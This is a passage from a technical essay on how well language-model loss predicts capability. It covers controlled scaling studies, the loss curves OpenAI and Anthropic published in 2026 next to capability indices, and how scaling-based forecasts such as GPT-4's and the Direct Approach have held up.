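The 39% is a share of the tasks tested on one collection of models, none larger than 6.9 billion parameters. Some tasks that showed no trend may have been too hard for models of that size, and a trend could appear in larger ones. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a frontier developer's forecasts will fail. It does show that people who assume a smooth curve for a well-known benchmark will often be wrong.

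Small changes in the experiment also altered the trends. Lourie, Hu and Cho found ten tasks that another group had tested on its own models, and the trends for three of them differed between the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in the other, which used fewer answer choices. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the trend was visible only in the study whose models covered a wide range of losses.

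Even the choice of held-out text affected which models did better at a given loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, measuring the loss of both on C4 and on program code. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, the RedPajama models scored higher than the C4 models at a given loss on C4, but lower at a given loss on code. This is likely because RedPajama includes program code and C4 has very little, so training on RedPajama lowers a model's loss on code without necessarily making it better at English conversation.

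### Same loss, different training text

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied the effect of training text more systematically. They used over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each set-up, they fitted a curve from the loss on ordinary held-out text to the loss on the right answers to test questions:

L_task = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task.

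E_text and E_task are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given text could reach on that text and on the task, and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one feature of the set-up at a time, trained new models and checked whether they fell on the same curve. Changing the model's size, context length or training settings made almost no difference, and changing the vocabulary or network design made little difference. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially.

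The table compares six models with about 420 million parameters, each after training on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, and Mamba has a quite different design. The held-out loss is averaged over five collections of text, and the loss on answers is averaged over five tests, two of which the table also shows separately.

| Training text | Design | Held-out loss | Loss on right answers | MMLU | HellaSwag |
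|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

The Llama models trained on C4 and on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, have the same held-out loss, but the FineWeb-Edu models predict the right answers much better. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest held-out loss but still predict the answers worse than the FineWeb-Edu models. Their average loss is low largely because some of the held-out text comes from the Pile itself, and their loss on that text is more than one unit below that of the other models. No training text is best for every task, since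 the C4 models have the lowest loss on HellaSwag.

These results are losses, and a lower loss on the right answer doesn't guarantee a higher score. On ARC Challenge, the Mamba models never did better than guessing, although their loss followed the curve well. The evidence on scores comes mainly from Du and colleagues, who kept the training text fixed and found that models with equal loss had equal scores, in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

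In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues describe a perplexity-capability correspondence, in which models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even when nobody can predict those capabilities in advance. The correspondence is a good approximation over the range of models that researchers have compared, but it can't be exact. Roberts and colleagues found that, at a given compute budget, the best model size is larger for knowledge questions than for programming. If a single loss determined every ability, the same size would be best for both.

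Predicting scores directly from compute has the same problem. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same design on the same sources of text, mixed in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Post-training can also change scores substantially while pretraining compute stays the same, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes.

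### What this means for reading loss as understanding

Two models with the same loss on a shared text can still differ greatly depending on what they were trained on, because models can reach the same average by learning different things. Loss on a shared text therefore doesn't measure general understanding. When two developers train on different text, the one with the lower loss may well have the less capable model. A fall in loss is much better evidence of progress when a single developer keeps the training recipe fixed.

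This is consistent both with the view that models store text and with the view that they learn methods, because a store can return only what went into it, and a model that learns methods needs examples of them. FineWeb-Edu may have helped with MMLU by supplying facts, supplying explanations or making the style of exam questions familiar, and we can't tell which from the losses.

Meta's Llama 3 experiments hint that larger models depend less on closely matched text. Researchers included GSM8k's published practice problems in a final stretch of training for two models. The model with 8 billion parameters improved by 24% on GSM8k problems outside the practice set, while the one with 405 billion hardly improved. According to Meta, the larger model could already reason well enough without such practice, though a model with a high score also has less room to improve. Meta excluded the practice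 problems from the released models' training text.

### Using the tokens instead of the average

Because the average loss doesn't show which tokens improved, several researchers have tried to improve score predictions by treating tokens separately. Ge and colleagues trained a program to weight each token so that the weighted loss matched the scores of more than 50 open models as closely as possible. On models not used in the fitting, the typical error was about three percentage points. They took the text from the benchmarks themselves, so part of the improvement could come from using relevant text.

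In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Ranking the models by their loss on web pages correlated only weakly with ranking them by benchmark score (rank correlation 0.36). The researchers then gave each model solutions written by stronger models and recorded its predictions for every token. A weighted combination of these measurements, fitted on four benchmarks at a time and tested on the other two, raised the correlation to 0.81. When they used a single measurement, they most often selected how frequently the model's first guess was right on rare tokens.

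Web loss was at a disadvantage here because the 18 models came from six families and had six kinds of post-training. But people who compare commercial models face the same mixture. Patel and colleagues also used their measurements to forecast scores later in a training run, at up to 18 times the compute, with about half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute.

Measuring a model's loss on written solutions can detect progress while its task score is still zero, because a model may predict the next step of someone else's solution even when it can't finish the problem itself. But the loss could also fall just because the model has learned how people usually write solutions.

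Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, dropped the assumption of a fixed curve. Their predictor, NeuNeu, is a small neural network with 19.5 million parameters. It forecasts a model's later scores from the model's scores so far and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 words of held-out text. They trained NeuNeu on 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 training texts, then gave it the first fifth of other runs and had it forecast the rest.

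Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, 44% less than the 3.56 for fitted sigmoids. The sigmoids had an advantage, because Hu and colleagues gave them the model's true later loss instead of a forecast of it. NeuNeu also gives an 80% range for each forecast, which contained the actual score 77.6% of the time. Given the start of two runs, NeuNeu picked the one with the better final score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoids.

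Most of this gain did not come from the token-level losses. Hu and colleagues trained two other versions of the network, one that received only the past scores and one that also received the average probability. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points.

| Task | Sigmoid, with true later loss | Past scores only | Past scores and average | Past scores and separate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
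| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Replacing the sigmoid with a network that learns from past scores produced about 90% of the overall improvement, and using the losses on separate tokens produced about 10%, or 0.16 points. Adding the average loss to the past scores did not help overall and made the forecasts for ARC-Easy and HellaSwag worse. The average loss seems to add very little once a forecaster has a model's past scores, while the losses on separate tokens still contain some extra information.

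NeuNeu worked on models well outside its training runs, including one that is only partly a transformer and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The sigmoids' error on these models was about four times as large as on familiar ones. NeuNeu also did well on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had left out of its training. However, all the tasks were multiple choice, and scores on writing programs or proofs may follow different patterns. NeuNeu also needs scores from the first fifth of a run, so it can't forecast a model's scores before training begins.

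## Loss and capability in frontier models, 2022 to 2026

In controlled experiments, models trained on the same text usually got similar test scores when their losses were equal. The companies with the most capable models change the text, the network design and the post-training from one release to the next, so this relation could easily fail to hold for their models. Outsiders could hardly check until late 2026 because the companies kept their losses secret. OpenAI published its losses on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. At both companies, capability rose a great deal during periods when the loss barely changed.

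### One scale for capability

Comparing loss with capability over several years requires a measure of capability that doesn't run out. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness k, and assumes that

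score = 1/(1 + e^(−k(C − D))).

A fitting program finds the values that best reproduce the known scores. Models don't all need scores on the same tests, as long as their tests overlap enough to link them. Only the difference between C and D matters in the formula, so Epoch AI could choose the units. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1 (both invented). A model with an index of 137 would score 43% on it, and one with an index of 149 would score 71%. The formula sets the size of a point, so the step from 130 to 140 may not be the same advance in ability as the step from 140 to 150. Any claim that progress in capability has sped up therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

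Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, AECI, which also covers models it has not released. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in publicly available ones. This may somewhat favour Claude in comparisons between the companies, but it matters less when comparing two models from the same company.

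### The two loss records

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a proposal that developers stop at agreed levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's losses and several objections to using loss alone as the limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also led the 2020 sweep over model size and data.

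OpenAI measured its base models' loss on a fixed sample of held-out text from its own code. The table gives the main results. The first two losses are OpenAI's rounded figures, reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others come from 机器之心's account of the charts.

| OpenAI model | Date | Loss | Perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 | – |
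| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | – |

The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by only 0.008 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that even GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had a barely lower loss, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason before answering. A large drop followed in 2026. OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

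机器之心 also reports Anthropic's losses, starting with the first Claude model. It dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released it on 9 November, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
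| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
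| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

### Why the two series cannot be compared in height

GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is more than three times as high as Fable 5.2's, yet the two models are only three points apart on AECI. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the losses differ so much because each company uses its own data and units. Program code typically has three or four characters per token, so a gap of this size could arise just from one company reporting loss per token and the other per character. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that each company tests on its own code, and one company's code may be more repetitive than the other's. O’Shei (2026) adds in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that vocabulary size changes the figure even for equally capable models.

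The loss fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2, but these percentages can't be compared directly because nobody has published the irreducible loss of either text. The reducible loss on OpenAI's code would have fallen by 33% if the irreducible loss were 0.3, and by 59% if it were 0.6. The curves can be compared only by when each company's loss was flat and when it fell faster.

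### Equal loss, unequal capability

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but it scored 137 on AECI and o3 scored 149. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

Loss and capability diverge mainly because developers measure this loss before post-training. OpenAI had used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, but not GPT-4.5, which was mainly a larger model. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability while the loss hardly changed. Models with identical losses may well share a base model.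 If so, the comparison between GPT-4o and o1 shows how much post-training and longer reasoning can add to one base model. It doesn't show that improving the base model has no benefit.

A comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which reasons at length, suggests that lower loss does help. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored 10 points higher on the index, though some of those points probably came from nine months of other improvements.

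Among recent Claude models, too, the gain in capability for a given drop in loss varies. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, while the unreleased November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2 with a loss 0.012 lower. The unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score.

OpenAI also reports that reasoning step by step does not lower a model's loss. This makes sense if much of the remaining loss comes from arbitrary choices. A programmer may call a variable "count" or "total", and thinking longer won't reveal which. Reasoning can still help the same model find a bug or finish a proof, because the answer follows from information already in its context. Loss on existing code therefore probably misses much of what reasoning adds.

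These comparisons fit poorly with the view that a model's capability is just the amount of text it has stored. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the base model's ability to predict text hardly changed. Raschka describes post-training as letting a model access knowledge it gained in pretraining, and easier access could explain part of the rise. But it can't fully explain how models solved problems whose answers nobody had written down. We can't tell from the losses whether reinforcement learning taught the models new methods or made them use methods they had already learned from text.

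A developer's choices can also raise the loss without making the finished model worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists changes to how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, additional training objectives, and a mismatch between the formats of the test and training text. A small difference between two models' losses may therefore reflect a change in how the company trained them. In the extreme case, a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss but could still be very capable.

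### Capability gained at a fixed loss

That last example comes from Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, who estimated in November 2026 how quickly capability rises when loss stays the same. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, so he could measure all their losses on the same text. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He took the losses from the base models and the ECI scores from the finished ones, corrected for differences in vocabulary, and fitted

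ECI = a − b·L + c·t,

where L is the base model's loss and t is the finished model's release date. The constant c is then the yearly gain in ECI for models with equal loss. The fit explained 90% of the variance in the scores.

| Trend | ECI points per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Open models at a fixed loss | 6.9 | 4.8 to 9.0 (95%) |
| Best open models, with loss free to fall | 13.3 | 11.6 to 14.9 (90%) |
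| First trend as a share of the second | 52% | 35% to 75% (95%) |

Roughly half of the progress in open frontier models would have happened even if the base models had not become better at predicting text. The other half, about 6.4 points a year, was associated with lower loss.

Post-training accounts for only part of the half that is independent of loss. The release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months, including how long the models reason and what text they trained on. In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, training on educational web pages improved test answers at equal loss, so better-chosen pretraining text could also raise c.

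It is also hard to separate loss from time with only nineteen models, since newer models tend to have lower losses. Stricter checks, such as using models from only one company, moved the estimate more, though 52% stayed within their margins of error. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

Earlier gains at the closed companies were faster. From GPT-4o to o3, AECI rose by 22 points in 11 months at almost the same loss, or 24 points a year. The three Sonnets gained about 16 points a year. Both rates are well above Ivanov's 6.9. His sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump from teaching models to reason. How much capability can rise at a fixed loss probably depends on how much easy improvement is left in post-training, and the 52% figure describes only one period.

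### OpenAI's loss since February 2026

Cotra and Denain at METR, an AI research non-profit, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses, excluding the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of roughly 4 to 10.

The factor is imprecise partly because the earlier trend was uneven. Most of the drop before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the earlier rate depends on how strongly the first model affects the fit. The later line covers less than a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, a quarter of the later rate.

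Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the change less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The result also depends on which models are counted. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and only slightly faster, by 0.022 a year, from Mythos Preview in April to Fable 5.2 in November. Replacing Fable 5.2 with the unreleased November model raises the second rate to 0.043. But companies have a model for some time before they release it, so ending a line of released models with an unreleased one exaggerates the recent pace.

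#### A problem with the measurement

OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published losses may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually raises the loss per token. If the new vocabulary needed 3% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.94 instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement that looked like almost no change. This could make it seem that models improved less before 2026 than they did. It could explain the steep fall in loss in 2026 only if OpenAI had changed the vocabulary again, this time to a smaller one.

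OpenAI also admits that the held-out sample is small. Every model is tested on the same sample, so an unusually hard or easy file affects all of them, and chance is less of a problem than it would be with a new sample for each model. The sample may also be unrepresentative, which would be a more serious problem.

OpenAI's test set consists only of code, and critics have objected that recent models are trained with more emphasis on code. That emphasis would make a model better at predicting OpenAI's code without improving it as much on other text. This would fit the finding by Roberts and colleagues that loss on code tracks scores on programming tests. Raschka also expects some of the gains from pretraining to come from working out how much code to include.

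Ivanov's results count against this explanation, though not decisively. He measured loss on three groups of texts newer than the models: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. Losses on the three groups were strongly correlated, and his main result was the same with each. However, open models could all have shifted towards code at a similar pace, and OpenAI may have shifted more sharply in 2026. Measuring the same 13 models' losses on new text without code would answer the question directly.

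#### Delayed work released at once

The steep fall may also have come from OpenAI catching up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas that had accumulated, and then trained several larger models in quick succession with its existing computing power. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been enough time, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months.

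gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but thinks other explanations have to do better than it. It does explain more than the code-only objection, because it covers both the flat years and the steep one. It also fits the less pronounced bend at Anthropic, which had no comparable standstill. If it is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the backlog has gone, whereas a lasting acceleration in research would keep the fall steep. OpenAI's unreleased model can't yet distinguish the two. Its loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is only about two months' progress at the 2026 rate.

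### Why ECI did not bend as well

If loss were a good measure of capability, a sevenfold acceleration should be visible in the capability indices, but neither ECI nor the METR Capability Index had a break at the corresponding time. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026 in a short note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. They suggest that a model's score depends on both the quality of its base model and how well it uses additional output tokens, and that these can improve separately. A model gains little from being allowed to write more unless it can use the extra tokens well, for example to write out a long calculation, check it and correct its mistakes.

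OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their improvement came from lower loss and how much from better use of output tokens. In an invented example, if lower loss added 1 point to ECI in 2025 and 10 in 2026, while better use of output tokens added 14 and then 5, ECI would rise by 15 points in both years, but loss would fall much faster in 2026. Both indices allow models to use output tokens flexibly, so neither would show the change.

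Some evidence supports this. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures of capability sped up when developers introduced reasoning tokens, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, all within a few months. Progress stayed linear on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. OpenAI has also found that models with lower loss can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, according to 机器之心. The explanation would have stronger support if models that had to answer immediately had improved slowly until early 2026 and then much faster, but neither finding shows this. Epoch AI itself suggests that progress on WeirdML did not speed up because reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted settings.

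The explanation also requires the two contributions to offset each other rather closely, which would be a coincidence. Alternatively, the relation between loss and ECI may not be linear. The index comes from a fitted formula, and equal drops in loss need not add the same number of points at every level.

Changes at individual companies make the mismatch clearer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration in the overall ECI frontier came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount about a year later. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR's analysis of AECI also found a speedup at Anthropic, with progress since October 2025 1.9 times as fast as before.

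| Company | When capability sped up | When loss began to fall faster |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mid to late 2024, about twofold | February 2026, about sevenfold |
| Anthropic | Late 2025, about twofold | During 2026, less clearly |

nostalgebraist thinks both accelerations in capability may have the same cause, the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. METR thinks AI probably drove much of Anthropic's gain by helping with the company's research, but cites no decisive evidence. Reinforcement learning explains why each company sped up once and by a similar factor. Research help from AI would more naturally speed up both companies at about the same time, though Anthropic might have used it earlier or more heavily. With one break per company, in noisy data, neither explanation is secure. On either account, though, the bend in capability came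 before the bend in loss.

### Why these records do not measure the return to data

OpenAI and Anthropic changed nearly everything about their models between 2022 and 2026, whereas researchers running a training sweep hold most things fixed. A new model can have more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D), but it can also have a better design and better training text, and these change the constants A, α, B and β in the loss formula. A single loss per model can't separate these effects. If a company doubled its data and improved its network design at the same time, the published curve wouldn't show which change had lowered the loss.

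Both companies published curves of loss against time, but not against data or compute. Raschka says he would still like to see OpenAI's plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Anthropic's limited disclosures suggest that larger training runs aren't the main cause of its recent progress. 机器之心 reports that, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Even 10^26 FLOP is only 2.6 times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Kaplan adds that algorithms have improved so quickly that a model's loss is a much better guide to its capability than its total training compute is.

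Data may still have mattered a lot. Anthropic uses some of its computing power to produce synthetic data and run experiments, and neither counts towards the compute of a single training run. Better text can also lower the loss without increasing D. In the small models that Patel and Han compared, improvements in text had contributed more than those in models. The same could be true of Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but a better network design could explain the published losses equally well.

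Ivanov's regression has the same limitation. The 6.4 points a year associated with lower loss include the effects of larger models, more text, better text and better training methods, so the share due to more text alone is unknown. To measure that share, a company would have to report how many tokens each model was trained on and how many were unique. It would also have to train at least a few models with the same recipe on different amounts of text.

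## Forecasts made from scaling curves and how they fared

Researchers have used scaling curves to forecast a model's loss, its test scores, the arrival of transformative AI and the year when developers will run out of text. Forecasts have been most accurate for loss and average scores, when the model was trained in much the same way as those already on the curve. Forecasts of new abilities have been much less accurate.

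### GPT-4's loss and coding scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful forecast. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is the irreducible loss, to smaller models trained with the same method. Each of these models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of the training text.

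OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Small models solve few of these problems, so their ordinary scores are of little use for forecasting. OpenAI had each model attempt each problem many times and took the logarithm of the share of attempts that succeeded. On this scale, going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 counts as much as going from one in 10 to success every time, so a trend can be visible even when successes are rare. The average of these logarithms followed an approximate power law in compute, which OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

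OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method needs problems that every model in the fit solves at least once, so it can forecast how a weak ability will grow but not when a missing one will appear. OpenAI also warned that some abilities remain hard to predict, and gave Hindsight Neglect as an example. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking when a good bet happened to lose or a bad one happened to win. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

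### Benchmark scores from loss and compute

Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, tried a longer extrapolation with public results. GPT-3's developers had tested eight models of different sizes, all trained on 300 billion tokens. For the small models, this was far more text than compute-optimal training would have used, so plotting scores against model size would have understated the benefit of scaling. Finnveden instead plotted scores against loss for 11 task categories and used Kaplan's scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach each loss.

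He concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $1 billion in 2020. He thought models would more likely than not reach those scores with 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute, and that better methods and hardware could lower the cost to $1–10 billion within ten years. He expected that a model that good could take over tasks such as customer service and routine research assistance, but probably not most economic activity.

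In 2023 Finnveden compared GPT-4 with his curves. He used Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 60 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of his benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | Compared with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 96.3 | Better |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 95.3 | About as expected |
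| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 87.5 | Worse |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 80.9 | Worse |

The average was on the trend. This supports the method only modestly, because two of the scores were so close to the maximum that many different curves would have fitted them. Finnveden had also replaced Kaplan's scaling law with Hoffmann's by then, which lowered the compute needed for a given score. His original forecast had therefore overestimated the compute needed to lower the loss, though his curves for predicting scores from loss held up fairly well.

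*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) extrapolated scores directly from training compute, using many more models. Over a tenfold increase in compute, its forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, were off by about 6 percentage points, and its forecasts for individual tasks were off by about 18. Gadre and colleagues also found averages much easier to predict than single tasks. A tenfold increase is a short extrapolation, since GPT-4 used about 60 times as much compute as GPT-3.

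### The Direct Approach

Even a perfect benchmark forecast isn't enough to predict when AI will be able to do a scientist's job. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, for predicting this from loss without benchmarks. They assume that if an expert cannot tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as competent as those scientists. The forecast then depends on how low the loss has to be for a model to pass that test.

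Imagine an ideal judge who knows both the true probabilities of human text, P, and the model's probabilities, Q. For each token, the judge compares the two probabilities, and the logarithm of their ratio is the evidence that token provides. On human text, the evidence averages D(P‖Q) per token, which is the reducible loss. A judge who starts with no opinion therefore needs about

ln(odds) / reducible loss

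tokens to reach given odds. Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.25 nats under the printed constants. Odds of 100 to 1 require 4.6 nats of evidence, so the judge needs about 19 tokens. Halving the reducible loss doubles the length.

(On text that the model wrote, the average evidence is D(Q‖P), which can be different. The scaling law gives only the first quantity, so the method uses it as an approximation.)

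People need much more text than an ideal judge does to reach a judgment. Barnett and Besiroglu call the ratio between the two amounts the slowdown factor. The median guess for it in an internal poll at Epoch AI was 53.

| Reducible loss (nats) | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens for a judge 53 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19 | 980 |
| 0.125 | 37 | 1,960 |
| 0.044 | 105 | 5,600 |

The last row matches Epoch AI's estimate of the length of a typical scientific paper. The scaling law then gives the compute needed for that loss. The two sets of constants for Hoffmann's formula produce very different results.

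| | Printed constants | Besiroglu refit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for a reducible loss of 0.044 | 3.9 × 10^28 FLOP | 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Training tokens | 1,300 trillion | 44 trillion |
| Extra compute to double the length again | 91 times | 49 times |

Correcting the constants therefore cuts the compute requirement by a factor of about 50, even with the same assumptions about the judge and the task. Barnett and Besiroglu had only the original constants, because the refit came out a year later.

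#### The forecast for 2029

Epoch AI combined the method with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast transformative AI, which it defined as AI that, if widely deployed, would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The model put the chance of such AI at 10% by 2025, 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI cautioned that these figures were not its researchers' overall views.

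Several inputs were guesses. The 80% range for how much text a judge should need ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The first version gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing transformative AI, so Epoch AI adjusted for that. It then lowered the remaining requirements because the method gives an upper bound. It cut their distance above 10^25 FLOP to five sevenths on a logarithmic scale, so 10^32 became 10^30. The median of 2029 depends heavily on these choices as well as on the scaling law.

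It is too early to score the forecast, but the assumption that it gives an upper bound looks sound. A model can do useful science without imitating scientists' papers, just as a Go program can beat every human player without playing like one. By late 2026 models were producing new mathematics, although most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is below both figures in the table. But better methods have made each FLOP more effective since 2022, so the comparison doesn't show how loose the bound is.

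#### Objections to the method

*Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, praises the idea but questions several assumptions. One is that people update in the right direction but too slowly. A judge who knew about the slowdown could correct for it, and real judges also take evidence for one answer as evidence for the other. Another assumption is that evidence accumulates in small steps. Even if a model's average loss is very low, a single rare error can immediately show a judge that a machine wrote the text, just as badly drawn hands identified the output of early image models.

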